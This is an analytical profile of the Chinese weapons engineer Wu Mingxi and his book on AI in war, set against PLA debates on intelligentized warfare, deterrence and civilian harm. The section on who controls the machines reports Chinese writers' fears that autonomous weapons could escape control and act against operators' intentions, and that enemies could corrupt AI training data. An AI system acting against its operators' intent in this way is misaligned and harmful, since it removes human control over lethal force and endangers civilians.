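# Wu Mingxi: Chinese weapons engineer and author on AI in war

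## Who is Wu Mingxi, and what is known of his career?

Wu Mingxi (吴明曦) is a Chinese defence-technology researcher who worked for decades on weapons and military equipment and wrote a book on how artificial intelligence will change war. The book was published in Beijing in 2020, and Routledge published the English translation, *Intelligent Warfare*, in 2022 under the name Mingxi Wu. He is deputy director of a committee on intelligent weapons in the China Ordnance Society, the professional association of China's weapons engineers. Most of the available information about his career comes from his publisher and people who endorsed the book, so it is limited and favourable to him.

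Foreign analysts of Chinese thinking about AI and war mostly read work by officers and military academics. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) relies largely on the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Many of the writers it surveys teach or do research at PLA universities and colleges. Wu comes from weapons development, which has moved quickly. A recent PLA exercise used the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state arms maker Norinco, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025). The system sent out drones, built a model of the battlefield from their live data, tracked targets, drew up strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. Artillery observers and staff officers used to do most of this work.

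In an October report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters described an autonomous Norinco vehicle that runs on AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Norinco, DeepSeek and the defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about their use of AI. Because the manufacturers disclose so little, a long book by Wu, who has spent his career around weapons development, is useful even if he speaks only for himself.

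### The ordnance industry and its ranks

"Ordnance" (兵器) in the Chinese industry mainly means land weapons, such as guns, munitions, tanks and other armoured vehicles. In 1999 the government divided the industry between two state-owned conglomerates, China North Industries Group (中国兵器工业集团) and China South Industries Group (中国兵器装备集团). Foreigners call the northern group, which is the larger, Norinco, a name it shares with its export company.

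Much of the scientific work is done by research academies and institutes that belong to these groups. The China Academy of Ordnance Science (中国兵器科学研究院), for example, belongs to Norinco. People move between the academies, universities and learned societies, or hold posts in all three at once. Baoming Li, a ballistics specialist whom the journal publisher KeAi lists as an editor, is a professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology and the director of a national key laboratory. He has also been the academy's principal scientist since 2012 and is a standing vice director of the China Ballistics Society.

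The China Ordnance Society is a learned society with committees for particular technical fields, and a seat on one of them is probably not a full-time job. One missile designer's profile on AMiner, a Chinese database of researchers, lists his seat on the society's rocket and missile committee under outside posts (社会兼职), along with journal boards and memberships of two American engineering societies. If Wu's deputy directorship is the same kind of position, it is a sign of standing in the field, and his main job was somewhere else.

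His rank, research fellow (研究员), is the highest research grade in Chinese research institutes, above assistant and associate research fellow, and is roughly equal to full professor. The English term can mislead because a research fellow at a British university may be only a few years past a doctorate. Many kinds of Chinese institute award the grade, so it does not show where he worked or whether he held a leadership position.

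### Intelligentized warfare and the forms before it

Chinese strategists divide the history of war into "forms of war" (战争形态) and have a test for when a new one begins. According to a 2019 PLA Daily article on the armed forces' website, 81.cn, a form of war has three elements: the technology of the equipment, the organisation of the forces, and the way they fight. A qualitative change in the equipment is decisive and leads to changes in the other two. A new form of war has arrived once all three have changed.

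So weapons come first in the theory, which may help explain why a weapons researcher would write about the future of war as a whole. That order is disputable. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, count the Napoleonic Wars among the conflicts that transformed how states understood war. But the infantry musket hardly changed in those years, and mass conscription and a new organisation of armies arguably mattered more.

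Chinese theory about the form of war has Marxist roots and is more deterministic than most Western writing. Puranen and Kukkola explain that PLA theorists treat the form of war as an objective condition that grows out of material forces, and that armed forces must adapt to it if they want to win. The PLA and the Communist Party leadership define the main attributes of the current form. Planners then base China's military strategic guidelines on that definition and on a judgement about where war is most likely.

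Chinese writers usually count four forms of warfare so far. Armies fought cold-weapon war with swords and spears. Gunpowder brought hot-weapon war, and the steam engine and heavy industry brought mechanized war, with its tanks, aircraft and warships. Informatized warfare (信息化战争), which the current guidelines name, depends on advanced sensors, information networks and precision-guided munitions working together as one "operation system". An army that fights this way tries to paralyse the opposing system by hitting critical points such as command posts and radars, or by disrupting the flow of information between them, and does not need to annihilate its opponent.

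AI and autonomous systems play the central part in intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). It would be the fifth form of warfare by the count of the Taiwanese scholar 謝 (2020), who judged in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in Taiwan's air force journal, that the PLA was then still observing, exploring and experimenting. Wu's translators call it "intelligent warfare", as do Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*.

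The Chinese government adopted the term "intelligentized warfare" late and has used it sparingly. Its 2015 defence white paper described war as moving towards informatization, and the next one, in 2019, added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, writes in *New Tech, New Concepts* that no official definition followed, so researchers have supplied their own. Iida gives two. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University define it as a form of war that rests mainly on AI technologies and methods. Li Minghai, at the same university, defines it as integrated war that uses intelligentized weapons and matching methods over networks of connected devices, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "cognitive" domains.

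The last item in Li Minghai's list, the cognitive domain, is the odd one for a Western reader. It means treating the minds of the enemy's people, from commanders to ordinary citizens, as a place to fight. Takagi points out that the US Defense Department's 2021 report on the Chinese military defined intelligentized warfare only by its technology and left out the cognitive domain.

The fourth and fifth forms differ most clearly in command. In informatized war, computers collect, process and pass on information, and a human commander decides. Xu Chunlei and colleagues, whose PLA Daily article Iida summarises, call such systems external tools of the human brain. They expect the next generation to work as an extension of the brain, with people and machines deciding jointly. The PLA is still debating how much the machine should decide. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science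 would let AI take command in fast tactical fights such as missile defence, except where the politics are sensitive or the situation is complex. They would also give it part of campaign planning. They would leave decisions on when to start and end combat, and on weapons that can cause mass casualties, to people, however good the AI becomes.

PLA writers also disagree about whether the fifth form is a real break. Li Shijiang's group compares AI to gunpowder and steam. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's infantry college, see intelligentized warfare as the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position, arguing that the new form continues the old one because AI is a kind of information technology, but that whether it also proves revolutionary depends on how far AI develops. This view seems the most sensible because it doesn't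 settle the question before AI has developed further.

Puranen and Kukkola cite a 2021 forecast by two Chinese authors, Hu and Sun. In its first phase, which peaks by 2030, AI handles routine work such as intelligence analysis. Autonomous drones and small swarms, increasingly outside their commanders' control loop, follow around the 2050s, and artificial general intelligence takes charge of whole formations at an unspecified later date. The forecast for the first phase already looks too modest, because Norinco's strike system was drawing up strike plans in an exercise by early 2025.

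### The career on record

Routledge's author biography is the main source for Wu's own career. Routledge credits him with decades of research on the frontier of defence science and technology, on equipment development, and on revolutions in military affairs, the usual term for periods when new technology changes how armies fight. It says his research focuses on AI and "intelligentization". A publisher's biography normally relies on what the author supplies, so it is good evidence for titles but weaker evidence for importance. The word "distinguished" before "research fellow" is praise and not part of the ordinary rank.

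Routledge's biography describes Wu as an expert in "military equipment and intelligence", where "intelligence" almost certainly refers to the military use of AI rather than to espionage or reconnaissance. The translation of Wu's book uses "military intelligence" in this sense, as in the chapter title "Military Intelligence and Intelligent Technologies". Chinese has separate words for the two meanings, 智能 for the intelligence of a mind or machine and 情报 for the kind that spies gather.

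Routledge's biography of Wu names only one post, deputy director of the China Ordnance Society's Intelligent Weapons and Equipment Technology Committee, and gives no start date. The same wording appears in listings that show both the July 2022 and January 2024 editions of his book, so the post dates from 2022 at the latest, but it is unclear whether he still holds it.

Yuanshen Lei, a former member of a state body that appraises academic disciplines, wrote in an endorsement of Wu's book that Wu "has been involved in developing and demonstrating several military projects", but did not name the projects or say what Wu did on them. Lei also says Wu has researched defence technology, armament and equipment for decades. This agrees with Routledge's account, but the two sources are hardly independent because both serve to present the same book.

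"Demonstrating" may be a translation of 论证, the first stage of a Chinese weapons programme, in which specialists debate whether a proposed weapon is needed and feasible and what it should be able to do. English versions of Chinese texts often render the word as "demonstration". If Lei used that word, part of Wu's work was making the case for new weapons before anyone built them, and a book of forecasts would be a natural extension of it. This is a guess from the English wording. The plain reading, that he helped to build and show off working systems, is also possible.

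The book gives little indication of his speciality. Its chapters cover a much wider field than land armaments, including unmanned, cyberspace, urban and "gray zone" operations and hypersonic weapons.

Neither the biography nor Lei's endorsement gives Wu's birth date, university or employer, or names a project. Wu's society post suggests that the employer is probably in the ordnance industry, and Norinco, the largest company in it, is an obvious candidate, but these are inferences. The biography also gives no military rank, and neither account suggests that Wu helped write PLA doctrine.

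Takagi warns that foreigners often mistake the personal writings of Chinese officers for government policy. The best-known case is *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book that two air force colonels published in a personal capacity in 1999. Its English edition carried the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, although China never adopted the idea as official strategy. The same caution applies at least as strongly to Wu, whose only named post is in a professional society.

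It is unclear whether Wu Mingxi wrote a July 2020 PLA Daily article on understanding "military intelligentization". Puranen and Kukkola's bibliography lists both the article and the 2020 Chinese edition of his book under "Wu, M.", but the article could also be by Wu Minwen or a third author. Wu Minwen had published a piece in the same newspaper in November 2019, cited by Iida, arguing that intelligentization is the advanced stage of informatization. Until someone checks the by-line, it is safer to leave the July article out of Wu Mingxi's record.

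## How did he come to write about AI, and who reads him?

Wu's book came out during a wave of Chinese writing on AI and war that the government had helped to start. Neither Routledge nor the people who endorsed the book say why he wrote it. Lei, who gives the fullest account of Wu's working life, describes him as "always concerned about the roles of new technologies in battles" and says the book treats science and technology as drivers of change in war.

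Writing about AI was probably a short step for a weapons researcher like Wu. A new weapon may take ten years to develop and then stay in service for decades, so its designers have to guess what war will look like by then. By the late 2010s, they had to take AI into account.

### The official turn to military AI

The PLA's interest in AI grew after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Within weeks, *China Military Science*, a PLA journal, published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command.

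In 2017 the Chinese government published its first national AI strategy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to Puranen and Kukkola's summary, the plan called for China to match the most advanced countries in AI applications by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. The plan mentions national defence and "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, but has no details of what the military would use AI for.

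That October, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up "military intelligentization". The same month, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, called intelligentization a chance for the PLA to overtake its rivals, using 弯道超车, a motor-racing phrase for passing another car on a bend. The 2019 white paper, with its remark that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon, followed less than two years later.

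China has still not published a strategic document on the military uses of AI, according to Puranen and Kukkola. The leadership had declared the subject important but said very little about it, which left individual authors a lot of room.

Pang Hongliang of the PLA's National Defense University had already used Wu's main title, 智能化战争, for a book published in 2018. Shi Haiming and Jia Zhenzhen published a book in 2019 on how AI would disrupt future warfare.

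### One book, several titles

National Defense Industry Press (国防工业出版社) published Wu's 智能化战争——AI军事畅想 in the first half of 2020. Puranen and Kukkola translate the title as "Intelligentised Warfare – Military Imaginings of AI". The last word, 畅想, means imagining freely, so a Chinese buyer would expect a lot of speculation. Routledge's subtitle uses "Prospects", which sounds more like a sober forecast.

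From June to August 2020, the press and the Chinese Institute of Command and Control held an online series about the subject, the "C2 Cloud Forum" ("C2" means command and control, the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to direct forces). Aiguo Fei, the institute's chairman, wrote in an endorsement of Wu's *Intelligent Wars* that Wu gave eight keynote addresses at the forum, based on the book. Fei found the chapters on AI and command especially useful.

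Despite its English name, the institute is a learned society (学会), like the China Ordnance Society. Eight keynotes is a lot for one speaker, and the invitation suggests command specialists took Wu seriously. But the forum was also a book promotion, since Wu's publisher was one of the two hosts. Fei does not say how many people attended or whether any were serving officers.

Routledge published the English translation in July 2022, and a paperback followed in January 2024. The book has 434 pages, with a translator's preface, an author's preface, sixteen chapters, concluding remarks titled "Is There a Bright Future?" and a postscript.

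The English text is almost certainly not a straight translation of the 2020 book. Routledge's description of Wu's book mentions the drone war in Nagorno-Karabakh and the remote assassination of Iranian nuclear scientists. Azerbaijan and Armenia fought that war between September and November 2020. The best-known killing that fits the second description, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's, was that November. Both came after the Chinese edition and the forum, so someone, presumably Wu, updated the text. The English edition is therefore an unreliable guide to what he thought in early 2020.

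The book's English titles vary partly because the Chinese title can be translated in more than one way. 战争 can mean "war" or "warfare", and translators render 智能化 as "intelligent", "intelligentized" or "intelligentised". The endorsers who name the book call it *Intelligent Wars: Prospects of Military Development in the Age of AI*. A German library catalogue lists *Intelligent wars* with the subtitle "visions of military development in the age of AI", and gives the published title as another version of the same work.

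*Intelligent Wars* and *Intelligent Warfare* are the same book. The catalogue's summary is nearly identical to Routledge's, but ends with "future civilized wars" instead of "future civilized warfare". Routledge most likely changed the title late, after the endorsers had written their comments and libraries had received the first details.

His name also makes citations of his work hard to count. Chinese puts the surname first, and Routledge reversed the order for English readers. The e-book service Perlego then mistook his given name for his surname, so the citations on its page for Wu's book credit it to "Mingxi". Anyone counting citations would have to search under Wu Mingxi, Mingxi Wu, "Wu, M." and "Mingxi" alone, and under at least three English titles.

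### Later articles

Wu reportedly published an article called 智能化战争时代正在加速到来 ("The age of intelligentized war is arriving faster") in 2021 in 人民论坛·学术前沿, an academic journal from the People's Daily group. The attribution is unconfirmed but plausible, because the journal was covering the subject that year. Puranen and Kukkola cite a 2021 article from it by M. Guo on the basics of intelligentized warfare.

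Their own reading covered Chinese books, journals and newspapers from January 2014 to October 2024, but they list nothing under "Wu, M." after 2020. This is only weak evidence that he stopped writing, since they were looking for the main ideas in a debate and did not need everything he wrote. There is no known article or interview by him from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether recent advances in AI have changed his views.

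### The endorsers

Six people, including Lei, endorsed the book, and most of them hold or have held senior positions in Chinese science and engineering. Fei is chairman of the society that co-hosted the forum, and Yi Zeng is its honorary chairman. (This may not be the well-known AI ethicist Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.) Zherong Wang belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, where membership is a national honour for engineers. Fuchun Sun heads the academic committee of Tsinghua University's computer science department.

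The sixth, Feiyue Wang, directs a state key laboratory on the control of complex systems at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. He is known for a theory of "parallel systems", in which engineers run an artificial model alongside a real system and use each to improve the other. Wu's book has a chapter called "Parallel Military and Intelligent Training", so Wang may be praising a book that builds on his own ideas.

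These endorsements are good evidence that Wu is well connected, since an obscure author would struggle to collect praise from Tsinghua, both national academies and a specialist society. They are little help in judging whether the book is right, because publishers print only favourable comments and none of the six criticises anything in it. Sun calls the book a "pioneering work in China's intelligent war research", but Pang had published a book on the subject two years earlier.

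The endorsements also show no sign of official approval. Routledge lists no military rank or post for any of the six endorsers, and none of them says that the PLA commissioned the book, adopted it or teaches from it.

### Does he speak for the Chinese military?

Wu's writing is probably not an authoritative statement of China's view of the form of war. The most authoritative statements are the military strategic guidelines, which still name informatized warfare. The defence white papers, which the State Council Information Office publishes for the government, rank below them. Textbooks from PLA institutions carry less weight than either but more than the work of an individual author.

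The National Defense University published an important textbook of this kind, the *Science of Military Strategy*, in the same year as Wu's book. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls the 2020 edition "a decisive doctrinal turn" because it makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and makes AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations essential to China's strategic outlook.

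Calling the textbook a "doctrinal turn" may be too strong, because the guidelines have not changed. But it does show what a leading PLA university wants officers to learn, which Wu's book cannot. The textbook is the better source for Chinese military thinking where the two agree, and it is safest to treat claims that only Wu makes as his own.

The PLA's own publications also print conflicting opinions. In May 2020, a few weeks before the Cloud Forum, PLA Daily (2020) ran a piece on the dangers of military AI under the heading 观点争鸣, roughly "contending views". Its author compared great-power competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side rushes out unreliable systems because none dares to fall behind, and warned that AI makes striking first more tempting by shortening the time an opponent has to react. Since even the army's newspaper prints articles that are one side of an argument,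 a book from a commercial or industrial press can certainly be one too.

Writers from the defence industry are nevertheless a normal part of the Chinese debate. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Sam Bresnick analysed 59 papers by Chinese defence experts from 2020 to 2022 and counted where the authors worked. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, had the most mentions with 14, followed by Norinco's Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering with 6. Among the seven most common affiliations, research institutes and laboratories of state defence companies had 23 mentions, and the two PLA institutions had 18.

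Bresnick's findings suggest that such authors don't talk up AI, even though their employers sell the equipment. Many of the experts thought that China was behind the United States but could overtake it by moving quickly. They listed problems with data, sensors, communications networks, technical standards and testing. Most of those who discussed the shortcomings of AI doubted that armed forces could use it responsibly and effectively in its current state. Wu's industry background therefore doesn't show whether he is an enthusiast or a sceptic.

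He may still have some influence. Puranen and Kukkola argue that a country's shared picture of war comes from debates among scholars and analysts as well as from official judgements, and Wu takes part in those debates. The clearest known case of Wu presenting his ideas to command specialists is the Cloud Forum, but there is no public evidence that his ideas changed a PLA plan or purchase.

### Readers abroad

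Foreign scholars know the book but have made limited use of it. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, cites the Chinese edition in a footnote to a 2021 article on AI in China's military. She lists it and Shi and Jia's book as examples of the range of titles that show the PLA's interest in the subject, a point that depends only on the book's existence. Inferring the PLA's interest from Wu's book is a little loose, since he has no known PLA post.

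Puranen and Kukkola go further and use its contents, citing eighteen pages of the Chinese edition and works by two other authors on how an army could gain "supremacy of intelligence" (制智权), an advantage in thinking and deciding that would matter more than having better information. The three works share one citation, so a reader cannot tell which part of the account comes from Wu.

They cite only the July 2020 PLA Daily article for a separate idea, the "hybrid intelligence" that human commanders and AI form together. Because it's uncertain who wrote that article, the citation doesn't establish that the idea is Wu Mingxi's.

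How often researchers come across Wu also depends on how they choose their material. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, for example, based their study on 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020. Wu's book came out during that period, but a survey of articles would leave out a book, however widely it was read in China.

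## What does he say AI will do to war, and what dangers does he see?

Wu thinks AI could lead to wars fought through unmanned and virtual systems, which may avoid much of the brutality and killing of earlier wars, according to Routledge's description of his book *Intelligent Warfare*. The description also uses the phrase "future civilized warfare". The description, chapter titles and endorsements show his conclusions more clearly than his reasoning, and they cover new ways of fighting in far more detail than what could go wrong.

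### Technology as the driver of change

Lei says Wu treats science and technology as drivers of change in war, which makes Wu sound like a technological determinist. In an endorsement of Wu's book, the Tsinghua computer scientist Fuchun Sun says that AI will affect future wars and that military needs will in turn drive AI.

The chapter lengths suggest that Wu still puts technology first. His opening chapter, on the global factors that influence warfare, has 10 pages, while the chapter on military AI and its technologies has 36. The publisher's keywords include "Civilian Technologies" and "Civil Military Fusion", so he seems to have expected armies to borrow a good deal from civilian industry. Norinco has since used DeepSeek's civilian AI to run its autonomous vehicle.

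Forecasts that begin with a new weapon often underestimate how opponents will respond to it. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the example of Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist of the 1920s. Douhet correctly predicted that aircraft would transform war, but he was wrong to think that strategic bombing could win one by terrorising civilians. Takagi points out that no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns.

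A weapons researcher may be less likely than most to make this mistake, because part of the job is working out how to defeat the other side's equipment. The keywords for Wu's book include high-power microwave weapons, which can disable drones.

### Ten transformations, eight applications and nine dimensions

Zherong Wang, the engineering academician, says Wu organises the book around ten transformations in the nature of war, eight applications of AI, and a set of evaluation criteria with nine dimensions. Neither Wang nor Routledge lists the items.

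The applications are the easiest to identify, because eight chapters in the second half of the book each cover one kind of operation: unmanned operations, cyberspace, hypersonic weapons, joint operations across all domains, "cognitive confrontation", global operations, cities, and the "gray zone" of coercion short of open war. The ten transformations are probably in the third chapter, "The Transformation of Intelligent Warfare", which at 46 pages is the longest in the theoretical half. The nine dimensions are probably in the last chapter, "Intelligent Construction and Evaluation". In Chinese military writing, "construction" (建设) usually means building up forces.

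Wu's engineering background shows most in the technical detail. The keywords include cognitive radio, software-defined networking, small satellite constellations and brain-computer interfaces. One chapter covers the evolution of the "OSoS", almost certainly the operational system of systems. An engineer would naturally think of an army as one large system, but PLA theorists do too.

The evaluation criteria are more distinctive, because few of the many writers who predict that AI will transform war propose a way to measure an army's progress. Their usefulness depends on what Wu's nine dimensions cover. If they cover only speed, range and firepower, an army could score well with systems that fail in unexpected ways. Including reliability would address the worries about standards and testing in Bresnick's study for CSET.

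### How AI would win a war

The best evidence for Wu's theory of victory is the passage on "supremacy of intelligence" that Puranen and Kukkola cite together with works by two other authors. In Chinese theory, each form of war has its own kind of supremacy. Mechanized armies sought superior firepower and manoeuvre, and informatized armies sought to know more than the enemy. In intelligentized war, the winner must also act on that knowledge first.

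Strategists describe this contest with the "OODA loop", a cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster forces its opponent to react to a situation that has already changed. According to Puranen and Kukkola, an army can gain supremacy of intelligence by having better algorithms, by having more and better data, and by disrupting the thinking of the people in the enemy's command system.

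The drone war in Nagorno-Karabakh, one of Wu's cases, appears to support this. Routledge's description lists such cases and then gives Wu's vision of unmanned and virtual combat, without explaining how he gets from one to the other. Other Chinese writers have spelled out similar arguments. In May 2021, an article in PLA Daily compared OODA loops (observe, orient, decide, act) in five wars. Its author put the cycle at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike a target made it nearly instantaneous. The author concluded that war was entering an age of "instant kills" (秒杀), in which a commander relying on experience alone would be too slow.

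The trend is real, but the conclusion goes too far. A drone that carries both a camera and a missile saves time because nobody has to pass the target to another unit. That doesn't show that a machine made the decision, and human operators flew Azerbaijan's best-known armed drone, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The five figures also seem to describe how quickly forces could hit a target. Hitting targets is only a small part of a commander's work, and planning a campaign still takes weeks or months.

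In July 2021 PLA Daily (2021) published another interpretation of the same war, as a contest between unmanned and counter-unmanned forces. Azerbaijan attacked air defences and ground troops with several kinds of drone, and Armenia fought back with its own drones, mobile anti-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. This lesson is more useful than the one about speed because it takes the opponent's response into account.

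Neither reading supports the hope that unmanned war will spare lives. More than 6,000 soldiers died in 44 days of fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh. Wu could fairly reply that the drones there mostly attacked people, whereas he imagines a war in which both sides send machines.

### Who controls the machines?

The public summaries of Wu's book contain almost nothing about human control of machines. None of the sixteen chapter titles, the keywords or Routledge's description mentions it, or ethics, law or arms control. Wu may discuss these subjects within the chapters or in the concluding remarks, "Is There a Bright Future?" But the publisher and the endorsers evidently did not think them the most important parts of the book, and none of them mentions any limit that Wu would place on autonomous weapons.

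Zherong Wang lists "war control" among Wu's topics. The phrase is probably a translation of 战争控制, the Chinese term for preventing wars, limiting them and ending them on acceptable terms. It refers to leaders controlling a war, not to a policy on human control of weapons.

The theory of supremacy of intelligence makes the omission more serious. If the side that decides faster wins, every human check puts an army at a disadvantage, and each army has a reason to remove checks before its opponent does. Commanders can partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance which targets a system may attack, where and for how long, because these limits take no time during the fight. But the limits work only if the commanders foresee the situation and the system recognises it correctly.

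Chinese writers were already discussing this danger when Wu's book came out. The May 2020 article in PLA Daily on the risks of military AI warned that human supervision of everything from tactics to strategic decisions could weaken greatly or even disappear. It also pointed out that an enemy can corrupt the data an AI system relies on, and that several AI systems on one battlefield may interfere with each other and cause accidents.

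By 2023 such warnings were common. Takagi read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published that year and found that 132 dealt with intelligentization. The writers of these acknowledged that unmanned weapons could escape control and act against their operators' intentions, and that biased training data could make AI malfunction. Some feared that a system without ethics or empathy might kill innocent people indiscriminately, and they wanted to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person takes part in the machine's decisions.

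Military decision-making was the most discussed use of AI in Takagi's survey, with 40 articles, ahead of unmanned weapons with 27. Some authors expected AI to take over decision-making in three phases. At first it would help commanders make better decisions, for example by finding similar battles in history. Next it would write reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans. In the last phase it would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. By then, the human in the loop would probably do little more than approve decisions too fast and too complex to check.

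Takagi argues that PLA writers accept the risks because they expect AI to create new forms of war in which many of today's problems no longer matter. One argument they make is that these problems are like horse manure in early twentieth-century London, which stopped being a problem when cars replaced carriages. But cars brought traffic deaths and air pollution. New forms of war are likely to bring new problems too, and losing control of weapons is a plausible one.

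### Escalation and deterrence

Zherong Wang, who endorsed the book, says Wu covers changes in strategic deterrence. Feiyue Wang, another endorser and a specialist in parallel systems, goes further and writes that AI makes possible new "informational" and "intelligent" kinds of deterrence that may replace nuclear deterrence. He also describes the book's mission as turning intelligent wars into "peaceful conflicts". These last two statements are Feiyue Wang's, though Wu may agree with them.

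AI is unlikely to replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Deterrence works when an opponent knows what will happen if it attacks, and everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does. The power of a military AI system is much harder to demonstrate. A secret system may not deter anybody, but revealing how it works helps the enemy to defeat it.

Chinese scholars writing in the same year as Wu disagreed sharply about what AI would do to war. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technology on the Form of War*, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) argued that AI would strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence and leave nuclear stability intact. They regarded current AI as a tool that processes data by clear rules and makes existing forces faster, cheaper and harder to destroy.

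Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器* ("Intelligent Weapons"), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Huang thought a country leading in AI would be more willing to use strategic nuclear weapons or threaten to, while one losing an AI war might use tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally. Huang also considered a new arms race unavoidable. The point about the losing side is the strongest of these and a serious problem for Wu's hope, because a country that has lost its robots might not accept defeat.

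Many of the writers in Takagi's survey shared part of Huang's concern. They feared that unmanned weapons would make unintended first strikes more likely, and that military operations could move faster than political leaders can decide, escalating a crisis unintentionally. Some of the experts in Bresnick's study also worried that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on its own side.

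A precise strike can also escalate a conflict when it works as planned. Wu's cases include the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. Li Xia (2020), a philosopher of science in Shanghai, called it a textbook surgical strike in *无人机揭开新战争范式的面纱* ("Drones Lift the Veil on a New Paradigm of War"). The strike killed about ten people. Iran responded by firing missiles at bases housing American troops. Hours later, its air defences, on alert for retaliation, mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

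### Could wars between machines spare lives?

Wu's hope has some basis. If machines replace soldiers at the front, fewer soldiers are there to be killed, and a government that loses a hundred drones is under less pressure to take revenge than one that loses a hundred people. Li Minghai, in a 2024 book that Puranen and Kukkola cite, also suggests that intelligentized wars could be less destructive.

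Takagi calls Pang Hongliang a pioneer who proposed the concept of intelligentized warfare as early as 2004. In 2018 Pang argued that governments would go to war more readily because autonomous weapons would reduce the money and political support it required. He expected great powers with advanced AI to use force more often against weaker countries. He thought limited wars could break out even between great powers, but that these would be easier to contain because mostly robotic forces could fight at sea or in deserts, far from cities.

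Both halves of Pang's argument could be right, in which case total deaths depend on which effect is larger. If machines halved the deaths in each war but made wars three times as common, total deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows the real numbers. More frequent wars are easier to believe in, though, because they require only one government that sees little to lose by fighting, while containment requires both sides to keep to the same limits even as one of them is losing.

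Another weakness is that countries mostly fight over places where people live, and a war over Taiwan would involve an island of more than 20 million people. Wu devotes a chapter to future urban operations, so he evidently doesn't expect all fighting to happen in empty places. The weaker countries Pang describes may have no robots to send, and would then have to fight with people.

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a PLA Daily article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng about artificial general intelligence, opens with an editor's note saying that technology has not changed war's violent nature or its coercive purpose. This seems right, and it is also a problem for the idea of war as a contest that machines can settle. Destroying an enemy's drones puts pressure on its government mainly because its people and cities are now exposed. If the government still refuses to give in, the winner has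 to threaten those people and cities or withdraw.

Pang imagined a tiny unmanned device, perhaps disguised as a small animal, that slips into the rooms of an enemy's leaders and threatens them or their families. Such a war might kill few people, but most people would not call it humane. The Japanese publisher nonetheless marketed Pang's book as a Chinese soldier's view of a new war that is "kind to people" (人に優しい).

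For these reasons, Wu's hope could come true, but probably not without political help, such as agreements that keep autonomous weapons away from cities or keep people in charge of decisions to escalate. In its summary, Routledge attributes the saving of lives to the fighting being unmanned and virtual, and mentions no such agreements.

### What the arms industry has built since

The public summaries of Wu's book give no dates or quantities, so only the broad direction of his forecasts can be checked, and there he has done well. The Norinco strike system that the PLA used in an exercise links sensors, command and weapons much as one would expect from his chapters on unmanned operations and the system of systems. Its strike plans also belong to the second of the three phases that PLA Daily's writers described in 2023. At the time, some of their colleagues thought existing AI could only assist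 with planning.

Norinco's products provide much less evidence about his hope for civilized warfare. A system that plans artillery strikes faster is useful against soldiers as well as machines, and nothing known about it suggests that it will reduce killing. An exercise is also easier than a war, in which the enemy jams communications and feeds false data to sensors. The experts in Bresnick's study doubted that the PLA could keep its networks secure and its communications working in a high-intensity conflict. Bresnick thinks open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so he counted recommendations for improvement as signs of present weakness. This may overstate some problems, but the experts may also have left others unmentioned.

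Outside analysts now pay most attention to whether the parts work together. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, judged that China could not soon catch up with the United States in military AI, partly because of American technology restrictions. They thought the PLA could partly compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or combining existing equipment in new ways. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper from March, call integration the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization. Wu's interest in whole systems and how to evaluate them has therefore held up better than his hope that machines will make war more humane.
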